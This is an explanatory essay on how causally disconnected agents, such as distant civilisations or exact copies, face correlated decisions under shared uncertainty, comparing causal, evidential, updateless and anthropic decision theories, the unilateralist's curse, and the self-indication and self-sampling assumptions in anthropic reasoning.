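# How distant agents' decisions become correlated when they share the same uncertainty about the universe

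## Distant agents, shared unknowns and the decision theories that connect them

Agents who can never affect one another may still have to act under the same uncertainty. Suppose two civilisations are so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. Each can use its resources either to settle the galaxies within its reach or to help the people already living at home, but not both. Settlement is the better choice if those galaxies are mostly empty, but not if other civilisations already hold them. Each therefore needs to know how often planets give rise to civilisations, and neither does. That frequency is the same for both, because it depends on physics, chemistry and biology that work the same way in both places.

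An unknown fact of this kind, with the same value for all the agents considered, is called a shared parameter. The two civilisations are correlated agents if the choice of either is evidence about the choice of the other. They can be correlated without any contact, just as two pupils who learned arithmetic from the same bad textbook will make the same mistakes in separate rooms. The limiting case is a copy, an agent who makes the same choice as oneself because they are in exactly the same state of mind. Whether such correlations should affect what one does is a question in decision theory, but the cosmological question of whether any such agents exist comes first here.

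### Who might be out there

The expansion of space is speeding up, which limits how far light leaving Earth today can ever reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts this limit at 16.5 billion light years, measured in today's distances, and calls the region within it the affectable universe. We can see further, out to 46.4 billion light years, because the light now arriving from there left when everything was much closer together. The two distances add up to 62.9 billion light years, the furthest that light could ever travel if it left at the Big Bang. Things further apart than this can never affect each other.

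The smallest figure is the relevant one for a choice made today. If two civilisations are more than 16.5 billion light years apart, nothing either does from now on will ever reach the other's home, so they are causally disconnected in the sense needed here. At more than twice that distance, even ships that both sent out today could never meet.

Ord's figures assume that dark energy, whatever drives the acceleration, keeps a constant strength. However, Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, used a survey of distant galaxies and quasars to trace how fast space has expanded, and found that dark energy that changes over time fits the data better. The preference is 2.7 standard deviations when they combine the survey with the cosmic microwave background (the afterglow of the Big Bang), and 3.2 when they add exploding stars. If the acceleration eventually stopped, Ord's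 limits would no longer hold, but the two civilisations would still have to choose billions of years before any message could arrive.

The curvature of space is one clue to how much lies beyond the limits. In flat space, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees at any scale. In closed space, which is finite and curves like the surface of a ball, they add up to more, and in open space they add up to less. Cosmologists express the curvature as a number that is zero for flat space and positive for open space. Adame and colleagues measure it at 0.0021, give or take 0.0011, which is very nearly flat but leans slightly towards open. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) describes the same mild lean in other recent work, and notes that the Planck satellite's 2018 data, taken alone, had leaned towards closed. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) treats Planck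 as the historical outlier and finds no robust evidence of curvature in most later measurements.

A flat universe is not necessarily infinite. Many people assume that it is, which *The Topology of the Universe* (Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2026) calls a long-standing misconception. Flat and open spaces can both wrap around on themselves, like the screen in an old video game where a ship that leaves on the right comes back on the left. Three decades of searching the microwave background for signs of wrapping have found nothing definitive, but the searches have excluded only some of the possible shapes and sizes. Infinite space is therefore a reasonable reading of the evidence, but no measurement has established it.

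A more theoretical argument comes from inflation, the hypothesis that space expanded extremely fast for a short time before the hot Big Bang. In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin argue that inflation generically produces regions like ours that are infinite in extent, and that quantum mechanics allows only finitely many distinct histories in any finite region over a finite time. With infinitely many regions developing independently, every history with a nonzero probability will, with probability 1, happen infinitely often. That includes our own history, so there are infinitely many exact duplicates of everyone on Earth. The physics goes back to Garriga and Vilenkin's *Many worlds in one*. Knobe and colleagues also address the objection that nobody can know about places nobody can see. They answer that we test theories on the part we do see, and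 that good evidence for a theory is evidence for what it implies elsewhere. That seems right, but it means the case for duplicates is only as strong as the case for inflation.

Tegmark (2003), in *Parallel Universes*, estimated how far away a duplicate would be, assuming infinite space filled fairly evenly with matter. A region the size of our observable universe has room for about 10^115 protons, unless it is extremely hot. Each of those places can be full or empty, which gives 2^(10^115) possible arrangements. One should expect to search about that many regions before finding a match, which puts the nearest one some 10^(10^115) metres away. For a single person, the corresponding distance is 10^(10^29) metres. Tegmark thinks the nearest copy is probably much closer, because the processes by which planets form and life evolves favour some arrangements over others.

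The edge of the observable universe is about 4 × 10^26 metres away, a number with 27 digits, while the distance to the copy has about 10^29 digits. A universe could therefore be vastly larger than the part we see and still contain no second copy of anyone. Exact copies require space that is infinite or effectively infinite. Most practical arguments about distant agents concern civilisations that merely resemble ours and reason somewhat as we do, and these require far less space.

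### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

Exact copies are still the best place to start because they show most clearly where decision theories disagree. Suppose two copies are in separate rooms, and each can either keep £1 for itself or have £3 sent to the other. Each cares only about its own winnings. Sending is usually called cooperating, and keeping is called defecting. The table shows one copy's winnings.

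| | The copy sends | The copy keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Send** | £3 | £0 |
| **Keep** | £4 | £1 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that one should choose by what one's act would cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* formulates this as a rule that the probability of an outcome may vary with the act only where the act influences the outcome. Nothing done in one room influences the other, so the probability *p* that the copy sends is the same for either choice. Sending is worth 3*p* pounds and keeping is worth 3*p* + 1. Keeping is worth £1 more whatever *p* is, so a CDT agent defects.

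Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. If this agent sends, it learns that its copy sends too, and it can expect £3. If it keeps, it learns that the copy keeps, and it can expect £1. EDT therefore recommends sending, and it can do so even when the players are not exact copies. If *r* is the probability that the other player makes the same choice as this one, the expected value of sending is £3*r* and that of keeping is £(4 − 3*r*), so EDT recommends sending whenever *r* is above two thirds.

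Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its evidence. The Alignment Forum's page on *Newcomb's Problem* describes a closely related family of theories, in which an agent decides as though it were choosing the output of its own decision procedure. Both copies run the same procedure, so its output determines what happens in both rooms, and a UDT agent cooperates, as an EDT agent does. UDT and EDT give different answers once an agent has learned something. Suppose that a fair coin picks one of the two players, both are told the result, and only the chosen player decides between keeping £1 and sending the other player £3. The chosen player now knows that the other has no decision to make. Sending the money would neither cause it to gain anything nor be evidence that it will, so both CDT and EDT agents keep the pound. Before the toss,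 however, a shared policy of sending had an expected value of £1.50 to each player, compared with 50p for a policy of keeping, so a UDT agent sends the £3.

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) proposed ADT, a version of UDT for agents who may have copies. ADT uses what he calls a linking, a restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents can make. A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads the agents to choices that make it true. For example, two copies who believe "we shall both choose the same" compare £3 for sending with £1 for keeping, so both send, making the belief true. If they instead believed "we shall choose differently", each would compare £0 for sending with £4 for keeping, so both would keep and the belief would be false. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do likewise, then maximises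 expected utility given that linking. Copies that follow ADT therefore cooperate. Agents who differ may disagree about how to divide the gains, and ADT can't determine their choices without an agreed way of dividing them.

Copies of an agent in distant galaxies cannot send each other money, but they may still care about what happens where the other lives. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) depends on that possibility. It is the proposal to promote distant agents' values because doing so is evidence that similar agents promote one's own.

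### Is cooperating with a copy a mistake?

The case for CDT is simple and hard to refute. A player cannot affect whether the other player sends or keeps, and keeping leaves them a pound richer either way. A friend who could see into the other room, and who cared only about the player's winnings, would say "keep" no matter what they saw. It is odd to reject advice that one knows a better-informed friend would give. On this view, EDT fails to distinguish getting good news from causing good outcomes.

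The case against CDT is that two copies who follow it get £1 each, while two who cooperate get £3 each, and everyone involved can predict this. The £4 that makes keeping attractive is available only if the copies choose differently, which they never do. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* makes the more general objection that defenders of CDT must say a rational agent sometimes picks an act less desirable than another available to it.

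A causal decision theorist can reply that the cooperators were lucky in their partners, and that each would have had £4 by keeping. The strength of this reply depends on whether it makes sense to hold the copy's choice fixed while varying one's own, which is the point in dispute. Armstrong observes that a common ancestor of the two players would want both of them to cooperate. CDT agrees if applied before the copying, because a commitment made then would cause both later choices, but it recommends keeping afterwards. However, distant civilisations had no common ancestor to bind them, and a causal decision theorist may accept that a good commitment can require an act that is irrational when the time comes.

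Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle which decision theory is correct. Any conclusion that treats a distant agent's choice as evidence therefore holds only for those who give such evidence some weight.

### What one's own existence is evidence for

Copies also raise a problem about belief. In a case Armstrong uses, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two identical people in identical rooms if it lands tails. The problem is what probability someone who wakes in such a room should assign to heads.

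Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one should reason as if drawn at random from the observers of some class that actually exist. Each possible world keeps its ordinary probability, and the random draw only determines which observer one is within it. Waking up was certain either way, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one should reason as if drawn from all the observers who might have existed, so one's existence favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers like oneself they contain. There are three equally likely positions, one under heads and two under tails, so the probability of heads drops to 1/3.

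Both rules have drawbacks. SSA needs a class of observers to draw from, and different choices of class can give different probabilities. SIA treats the fact that one exists as strong evidence for crowded universes, before any astronomical observation. Both also break down when the number of observers is infinite, as cosmology suggests it may be. The usual remedy is to count per unit of space. Knobe and colleagues define the frequency of living planets as the share found inside a sphere, in the limit as the sphere grows. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a study of how common expanding civilisations are, uses a large finite volume and calculates averages per region the size of our observable universe. ADT avoids choosing between SIA and SSA by using only the probabilities that an outsider would assign, and Armstrong shows that it can produce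 betting behaviour like that of either rule, depending on what the copies care about.

### What a shared parameter can do

A shared parameter can affect a decision in three separate ways, and the same parameter may work in several of them at once.

A shared unknown parameter can make distant civilisations' choices alike, because each civilisation learns about the parameter from nearby observations that depend on its true value. Agents who never meet therefore tend to gather similar evidence and lean the same way. For instance, if civilisations are rare everywhere, astronomers in both of the places described at the start will see no sign of others, and both will be inclined to build the ships.

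A parameter can also determine how many correlated agents there are and how much each controls. As one of these quantities rises, the other can fall. If planets often give rise to civilisations, for example, more agents face the choice about settlement, but each controls fewer galaxies.

Finally, a parameter can correlate outcomes, so that many agents' projects succeed or fail together. If no ship can survive the crossing between galaxies, every civilisation that chose settlement loses its fleet. This holds even if the civilisations reason differently and share only the laws of physics, and a follower of CDT has to account for it as much as anyone else.

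## Two agents who estimate the same unknown quantity

Agents who study the same unknown fact will often reach the same conclusion, but neither necessarily learns anything about the other from its own choice. A small model shows why.

Suppose two civilisations are 20 billion light years apart. Neither can reach the other's home, but ships that both send out today could meet in the galaxies between them. The shared parameter is how well ships survive such a crossing. It is equally likely to be high, in which case the ships arrive, or low, in which case they are lost. Each civilisation runs its own tests, which give it a private signal that is right 80% of the time, and the two signals' errors are independent. Each civilisation launches its ships if its signal is high.

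An outsider who knows all this, but has seen neither signal, expects each civilisation to launch with probability 0.5. Suppose the outsider learns that one of them has launched. Its signal must have been high, so the probability that the parameter is high rises to 0.8. The other civilisation gets a high signal with probability 0.8 if the parameter is high and 0.2 if it is low, so it launches with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the first civilisation had not launched, this probability would have been 0.32.

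The civilisation that launched is in a different position, because it read its signal before it chose. On seeing the high signal, it already expected the other to launch with probability 0.68, and its own launch doesn't change that probability. Philosophers say that the signal "screens off" one choice from the other. Weatherson takes the definition from Hans Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time*, in which C screens off the correlation between A and B if B makes A more probable, but doesn't change the probability of A once C is given. Here A and B are the two launches and C is the signal.

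Shared evidence alone therefore gives an EDT agent no reason to act differently from a CDT agent. Each should infer what it can about the other civilisation from its own signal, without treating its own launch as further evidence.

### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT have long used the same reasoning to answer a standard objection. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a brain lesion causes both a desire to smoke and lung cancer. Smoking would then be a sign of cancer, and EDT seems to advise a person who enjoys it to abstain, although abstaining would not remove the lesion. Defenders reply that the lesion leads people to smoke by producing a desire, or "tickle", which they can notice before deciding. Once a person has noticed the desire, acting on it provides no further evidence of cancer, so EDT lets the person smoke.

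Most decisions involve no such obvious sensation. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) describes how Ellery Eells extended the defence to them. Eells assumed that a hidden cause can influence a rational person's choice only by shaping their beliefs and desires. Someone who knows their own beliefs and desires has what Eells called a metatickle, which plays the same role in the argument as the felt desire. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, thought people have this knowledge at the end of deliberation, and he applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. He thought that once a prisoner has settled on a preference, they know nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as they will after acting. If that were always true, EDT would give copies no reason to cooperate.

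*Is EDT correct?* tries to construct a counterexample to EDT from a shared parameter, an unknown law of physics that affects both whether an agent chews gum and how many planets the universe contains. Chewing gum might then seem to be evidence about the number of planets. The paper argues that the counterexample fails because of the tickle defence. The agent can notice an inclination to chew before acting on it, and chewing then provides no evidence about planets beyond what the inclination already gave.

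David Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent who knows its own beliefs and desires, but pointed out that decision theory should also advise the rest of us. People can misjudge how strong their desires are, and things other than beliefs and desires can influence what they do.

Brian Skyrms used Newcomb's problem to show that even an ideal agent may fail to reach a decision. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box holds $1,000, and the agent may take the closed box alone or both. CDT recommends taking both, while EDT recommends taking the closed box alone unless a metatickle screens off the choice from the contents. In Skyrms's model, the agent gradually shifts towards whichever option currently looks better, and the correlation between its choice and the contents weakens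 as it grows surer of what it will do. An agent that starts out leaning towards the closed box alone may therefore reach a point where taking only that box makes the million just 0.001 more probable. The two options then have the same expected value, and deliberation stops with the agent undecided.

Huttegger replies that an agent in this state still has something to learn, because its choice and the contents of the box remain correlated. In Huttegger's models, the correlation keeps shrinking even when the options are tied, and the agent ends up certain to take both boxes, as CDT recommends. The result fails if the agent believes that hidden factors also influence its choices, so that someone else could predict those choices better than it can. Huttegger regards this as an uncomfortable position, in which the agent does not expect to act purely on its own beliefs, values and decision rule.

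Arif Ahmed, one of EDT's main defenders, accepts the tickle defence for the smoking case, provided that the lesion influences the choice only through the person's current beliefs and desires and that the person knows these well enough. But he doubts that this covers every prisoner's dilemma, because two similar people may also resemble each other in how they reason from their desires to a decision, or in how they carry it out. Suppose each can take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if the other leaves theirs. EDT recommends leaving the $1,000 if the other person makes the same choice with probability above 50.05%, so even a faint correlation is enough if it remains despite self-knowledge.

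Ahmed's distinction seems right, and it matters for distant agents. A civilisation can read its signal before it acts, but it may only learn how it will reason from that signal by doing the reasoning.

### When the rule is shared

The clearest case of a shared rule is a pair of artificial agents with identical source code, the example that *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) uses to introduce ECL. The two civilisations are less alike than that, but suppose each is sure the other will reason as it does. One of them has a low signal and does not yet know which rule its reasoning will lead it to adopt. It gives even odds to launching only on a high signal and launching whatever the signal.

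Before deciding, the agent with the low signal expects the other agent to launch with probability 0.66, the average of 0.32 under the first rule and 1 under the second. If it launches, they must both be following the second rule, which is to launch whatever the signal, and the probability rises to 1. If it stays at home, the probability falls to 0.32. Its choice is now evidence about the other agent's choice even though it knows its own signal, because the signal doesn't determine which rule they both follow. If its signal had been high, its choice would not have been evidence about the rule, because an agent with a high signal launches under both.

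This can change the best action. Suppose both civilisations are altruists who want the greatest total benefit, wherever it occurs. Each launch reduces that total by 1. Settling the galaxies between them adds 6, but succeeds only if both civilisations launch and the parameter is high.

| Rules the two civilisations follow | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Both launch only on a high signal | 0.92 |
| One launches only on a high signal, the other always | 0.90 |
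| Both always launch | 1.00 |

If both follow their signals, the project succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 and brings in 1.92 on average. Each launches half the time, which costs them 1 together on average and leaves 0.92. If both always launch, the project succeeds half the time and brings in 3 on average, at a cost of 2, which leaves 1. They lose more ships that way, but a misleading signal never keeps one fleet at home and makes them miss a good opportunity.

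Suppose a civilisation receives a low signal and assumes that the other follows its own signal. The parameter is high with probability 0.2, and in that case the other launches with probability 0.8. The expected gain from launching is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 × 6 = 0.96, but launching itself subtracts 1, which leaves a net loss of 0.04. If the other does launch, the two signals cancel out and launching is well worth it, but there is a 68% chance that the other has not launched. The civilisation therefore doesn't launch either, and if both reason this way they end up with 0.92. As the middle row shows, neither can do better by changing its rule alone.

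The answer changes if each civilisation chooses a rule before it reads its signal, and takes its own choice of rule as evidence about the other's. It then compares 0.92 with 1.00 and chooses to always launch. A UDT agent still launches even if its signal is low.

An EDT agent that first considers the choice after reading a low signal reaches a different conclusion, even if it is certain that the rule is shared. If both agents always launch, the expected total is 0.2 × 6 − 2 = −0.8. If both follow their signals, this agent does not launch, and the only expected loss comes from the other's wasted launch, which has a probability of 0.32, so the expected total is −0.32. The agent therefore prefers to follow its signal. The shared rule changes what an EDT agent does here only if the agent commits before reading its signal.

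A CDT agent may also launch on a low signal, but for a different reason. It cannot control the other agent's costs, so if it is confident that the other always launches, its own launch adds 0.2 × 6 − 1 = 0.2. Launching is worthwhile if there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other always launches rather than following its signal. However, a CDT agent cannot treat its own choice as evidence that the other always launches.

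The theories disagree less here than in the prisoner's dilemma between copies, because the two civilisations want the same thing and both arrangements are stable once each expects the other to keep to them. Treutlein analyses such cases with "dependency equilibria", which are joint beliefs about everyone's actions under which each agent's action is best by EDT's standard. The civilisations would do better than under either arrangement if they could communicate and pool their signals. They would then launch unless both signals were low, and the expected total would be 1.56.

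### Whether there is a right answer about correlation

The outsider's figure of 0.68 depends on how accurate the tests are, and anyone who could observe many such pairs of civilisations could check it. A belief that two agents share a rule is harder to check, because it predicts both what the other would do if this agent launched and what the other would do if this agent stayed at home. Each decision happens once, so at least one of these predictions is never tested, and neither is tested when the civilisations are far apart.

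Martín Soto argues that beliefs about how strongly one agent's action is evidence of another's do not track any direct ground truth, so there is no obvious way to resolve disagreements about them. For example, two EDT agents might have to decide jointly whether to act, partly because their acting might be evidence that a third agent will do something they want. They may know the same facts about the third agent and still disagree about how strong that evidence is. Soto suggests that such differences could make it hard or even impossible in practice for agents to trade without communicating.

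In the launch example, if one civilisation believes that the rule is shared and the other does not, the first always launches while the second follows its signal. The total is then 0.90, which is worse than if neither had thought about correlation.

Soto's argument is weak when applied to identical programs, because running one on a given input shows what the other would do with it. It is much stronger for agents who merely resemble each other. Whether two civilisations follow "the same rule" depends on how finely the rule is described, and their behaviour doesn't determine which description to use. A civilisation could reasonably be very unsure how much its own choice reveals about the other's, and in many arguments about distant agents the recommendation depends on how much it reveals.

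### Seeking evidence about correlations

An agent that is unsure how closely another resembles it may be able to find out more. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden examines when an EDT agent would want to do so. He sets aside agents who predict each other, and assumes that choices are correlated only because the agents may be following similar algorithms. The strength of a correlation is then the probability that the other agent acts if this one does, minus the probability that it acts if this one does not. In the launch example, this is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 from the outsider's perspective, and zero for a civilisation that knows both its signal and its rule.

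In the copies' dilemma, two agents can each pay $1 to send the other $3. An EDT agent pays if the chance that the other makes the same choice is above two thirds, which corresponds to a correlation of strength one third. If both agents can run a test that shows whether the strength is 0.5 or 0.1, and the two results are equally likely, then paying without the test loses 10 cents on average. Paying only after a result of 0.5 gains 25 cents on average, so both agents should run the test if it costs less than that. In symmetrical cases like this one, an EDT agent treats evidence about correlations much as a buyer treats evidence about the quality of goods.

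The test might reveal which algorithm the other agent uses. Finnveden also allows for an agent that has all the facts and wants to know what it would conclude about the correlation after more philosophical reflection. Soto's problem remains in that case, and Finnveden warns that ordinary probability theory handles this kind of uncertainty badly.

Some information removes the correlation an agent is trying to estimate. Suppose Alice wants to know how much Carol's choice reveals about her own. If she includes her own decision among the known facts, Carol's choice reveals nothing about it, because Alice's decision is then fixed whatever Carol does. Finnveden shows that evidence that is not an effect of Alice's decision avoids this problem. Such evidence may raise or lower her estimate of the correlation, but it doesn't change the estimate on average.

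When evidence runs in only one direction, an agent can gain by paying someone even though her choice is no evidence about that person's. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's, and Carol's about Alice's, each with a strength of 0.5, and none of these holds in reverse. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice wants Bob to pay her, which for Bob means paying the person whose choice is evidence about his own. Alice does the equivalent by paying Carol. This costs her $1 but raises the amount she expects from Bob by $1.50, so she gains 50 cents on average.

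Now suppose each of them can spend 10 cents to find out whether a given link is perfect or absent. Alice might check her link to Bob and pay Carol only if it is real. But Bob would then probably check his link to Carol in the same way and often send nothing, so Alice's expected gain drops to 15 cents. If she instead checks Carol's link to her and pays Carol only if it is real, she gains 90 cents. She should investigate whose choices are evidence about hers, but she doesn't need to investigate whose choices hers are evidence about. Finnveden finds this puzzling.

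It also matters when the correlation holds. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice and Bob each design a successor, and the successors then decide whether to pay $1 to send the other side $10. The successors' choices may be closely correlated, but Alice's choice of design gives her no evidence about Bob's design or what his successor will do. As an EDT agent, she therefore designs a successor that never pays. Likewise, an EDT civilisation choosing a rule in advance will choose "always launch" only if its choice is evidence about the other civilisation's choice of rule. Otherwise, if it expects the other to follow the signal that the other receives, it compares 0.92 with 0.90 and follows its own signal.

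### When one actor is enough

Either civilisation in the launch example can spoil the project by staying at home, but in other situations any one agent can bring about a result for everyone by acting alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers agents who all want the common good and each estimate the value of an initiative with an independent error. Each goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If the initiative is in fact harmful and each agent has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of *N* agents acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a 10% error rate, this is 41% for 5 agents and over 99.99% for 100. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can occur even when every agent is unselfish and unbiased, because the most optimistic agent determines whether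 the initiative happens, and the most optimistic of many estimates is usually too high.

This form of the curse threatens civilisations that can affect the same regions, for example if several of them could release self-copying probes into the same galaxies. Civilisations that can never affect one another are safe from it, because a mistake in one region does no damage in the others.

The curse also depends on the errors being independent. If a hundred civilisations relied on the same theory, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance that any of them acted wrongly would stay at 10%. A shared parameter makes the agents' estimates similar because they all tend towards the same true value, but the errors around that value can still be independent.

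Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents reduce their willingness to act alone by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. Most obviously, they can share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. If they still disagree, they can leave the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's tendency to act too often, though it wouldn't correct that person's own mistakes.

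Distant civilisations cannot vote or consult one another, but two of the proposals require no contact. An agent can imagine a vote among all those able to act, and go ahead only if it expects a majority in favour. It can also correct its own estimate. The winner of an auction tends to be the person who most overestimated the prize, so a careful bidder asks what the prize is probably worth if everyone else has valued it less. Similarly, an agent can suppose that it is the only one in favour and ask whether the initiative would still look worthwhile.

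Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best thresholds for initiatives whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, when each agent's error has the same spread. A lone agent should act on any estimate above 0. With two agents the best threshold is 0.54, and with four it is 1. These figures assume that all the agents use the same threshold, so the solution is again a shared rule, and each agent needs some idea of how many others there are. When any agent can spoil a project, agents should instead be more willing to take part than their own estimates suggest. The two civilisations that always launch are an extreme example.

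Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own principle of conformity. Much of what we now regard as progress began with people who defied the majority, and the principle might have stopped them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful defiance may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the historical record more weight and concludes that unilateral action has been beneficial on the whole. The mathematics is undisputed, but it cannot show how strongly other pressures already discourage people from acting alone.

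Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but notes that institutions often deal with the problem without anyone correcting their estimates. A researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such protection exists, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Civilisations that have never met share no institutions, so each would have to make the correction for itself.

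## How many agents choose as we do

The two civilisations in the launch example knew that there were two of them. Real agents don't know how many others reason as they do. That number is also a shared parameter, since it is the same for every agent it counts, and the larger it is, the more is at stake if they all choose alike. We can learn little about it from astronomy, because most of these agents would be too far away to see, but some philosophers have argued that our mere existence is evidence about it.

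### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, describe physicists in the year 2100 who have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. No other consideration favors either theory, and the physicists are about to run a simple experiment that will refute one of them. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because, by SIA, the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely, since it implies a trillion times as many observers.

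The philosopher has applied SIA correctly, and Bostrom and Ćirković regard the result as close to a refutation of SIA. SIA's main attraction is that it counters the Doomsday argument, which makes early extinction look far more likely than the known dangers would suggest. Each of us is roughly the 70 billionth human to be born. Under SSA, we reason as if drawn at random from all humans who will ever live, so being born this early is a thousand times more probable if there will be 200 billion humans in total than if there will be 200 trillion. SIA favours the larger total by the same factor, so the two effects cancel exactly.

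Ken Olum, who defends SIA, accepts that the philosopher would be right if the two theories started out equally probable, but he questions whether they should. Suppose a stranger offers to give you $10 tomorrow for $1 today. You would probably refuse, even if the stranger promised $10 million, so your confidence in the promise must fall at least as fast as the sum rises. Perhaps our confidence in a cosmological theory should likewise fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. Bostrom and Ćirković reply that scientists prefer theories with few assumptions, not little matter, and that cosmologists are not reluctant to propose enormous universes.

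They also describe a second case, in which the rival theories agree about the size of the universe but differ by a factor of a trillion in how densely observers populate it, so a penalty for size makes no difference. The philosopher bets heavily on the dense universe, and the experiment favours the sparse one. The result has a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, so the philosopher is still almost certain of the dense universe and accepts the same bet again.

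That looks less foolish if we count philosophers. Suppose every civilisation runs its own test. In the dense universe, only one test in a million wrongly favours the sparse theory, but there are a trillion times as many tests as in the sparse universe, so a million times as many philosophers would see this result. SIA and SSA disagree about whether philosophers who may not exist should affect what an actual philosopher believes.

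### A bet made by all the copies at once

ADT avoids that disagreement because it addresses only what the philosopher should do. For identical copies, Armstrong derives the answer from three principles. The first is that an agent can commit its future selves to a decision if they remember the commitment and share its preferences. The second is that how a decision problem arose doesn't matter, so copies who never had a common ancestor should choose as they would if they had one. The third, which matters only for selfish agents, is that agents should choose the same way in any two situations that offer the same possible joint choices with the same payoffs. Combinations in which identical copies choose differently don't count as possible, because they can never occur.

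Suppose there are two equally likely universes, one with a single copy of an agent and one with 1,000 copies. Every copy can buy a ticket for *x* pounds that pays £1 if the large universe is real. A machine sells the tickets, so nobody else gains or loses. No copy can tell which universe it is in, so either all of them buy or none does.

The first two principles imply that the copies should do what a common ancestor would have wanted. A total utilitarian ancestor adds up the results, with one copy losing *x* in the small universe and 1,000 copies each gaining 1 − *x* in the large one. The expected total is ½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 1,000 × (1 − *x*), which is positive as long as *x* is below 1000/1001, or about 99.9p. An average utilitarian ancestor divides the total gain in the large universe by the 1,000 copies who share it. The expected average is ½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*), so the copies should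 pay no more than 50p.

These prices match the probabilities that SIA and SSA assign to the large universe, which are 1000/1001 and 1/2. Someone who considers only their own ticket should pay up to its expected value, so a believer in SIA pays 99.9p and a believer in SSA pays 50p. The total utilitarian who follows ADT doesn't think the large universe is more likely than the small one, but pays the same as the believer in SIA because they count 1,000 times as many tickets in the large universe.

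Armstrong notes that an EDT agent who uses SSA generally makes the same choices as a CDT agent who uses SIA. We therefore can't work out an agent's beliefs from its bets. The table shows the highest price a total utilitarian would pay under each combination.

| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | 1/2 | 1000/1001 |
| **EDT** | 1000/1001 | 1,000,000/1,000,001 |

The EDT agent who uses SIA counts the copies twice, once when judging how likely the large universe is and again when adding up the winnings. This agent would buy at 99.99p, even though a policy of buying at that price had an expected loss of about 45p before anyone knew which universe was real. Some people conclude that one must give up either EDT or this kind of updating, but *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues for keeping both. A defender can say that an agent who already exists need not choose by how things looked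 from outside. *Anthropics without Reference Classes* instead recommends thinking of oneself as all one's copies at once, which leaves only the ordinary probabilities of each universe.

For average utilitarians, the price also depends on how many other people exist. If both universes contain 1,000 other people, the tickets affect the average less, particularly in the small universe, where a single loss is now spread over 1,001 people. The copies should then pay up to 99.8p. SSA's probabilities similarly depend on which class of observers it uses. If that class includes the 1,000 other people, SSA also gives the large universe a probability of 99.8%.

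Selfish copies also divide into two kinds. Some care only about one particular body, which had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one created in the small universe. This makes their possible loss a thousand times less likely, so they pay up to 1000/1001. Others identify with whichever copy exists in the small universe and pay up to 1/2.

### Does ADT make the philosopher less presumptuous?

In the original story, ADT recommends that a total utilitarian philosopher accept bets on the populous theory at odds of about a trillion to one, because a trillion times as many philosophers collect the winnings if that theory is true. Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher would bet only at even odds, but by his own account of selfishness, this is true only of a selfish philosopher who identifies with whichever copy exists.

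In either case, the decision depends on the number of philosophers who choose alike, not the total number of people. Armstrong points out that if each universe contained a single presumptuous philosopher, even SIA would give no reason to favour the more populous universe. Any given observer would be more likely to exist there, but correspondingly less likely to be the philosopher.

An obvious objection to ADT is that it leaves open which theory the physicists should believe. Armstrong replies that the usual arguments for having a definite probability fail here. For example, we might judge a probability by how often guesses based on it come true, but with copies the answer depends on whether we count every copy's guess or count each coin toss only once. Betting arguments don't settle the probability either, because the best bet depends on how much the copies care about one another. This reply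 seems right, but a physicist who doesn't plan to bet may still reasonably ask which theory is true.

ADT also makes the philosopher's behaviour easier to justify, but not much less extreme. A total utilitarian choosing between a project that helps only in the populous universe and one that helps only in the less populous universe would almost always choose the first, and might ignore an experiment's result to do so. Armstrong considers this no stranger than maximising expected utility when large benefits have small probabilities, which critics of expected utility already find strange.

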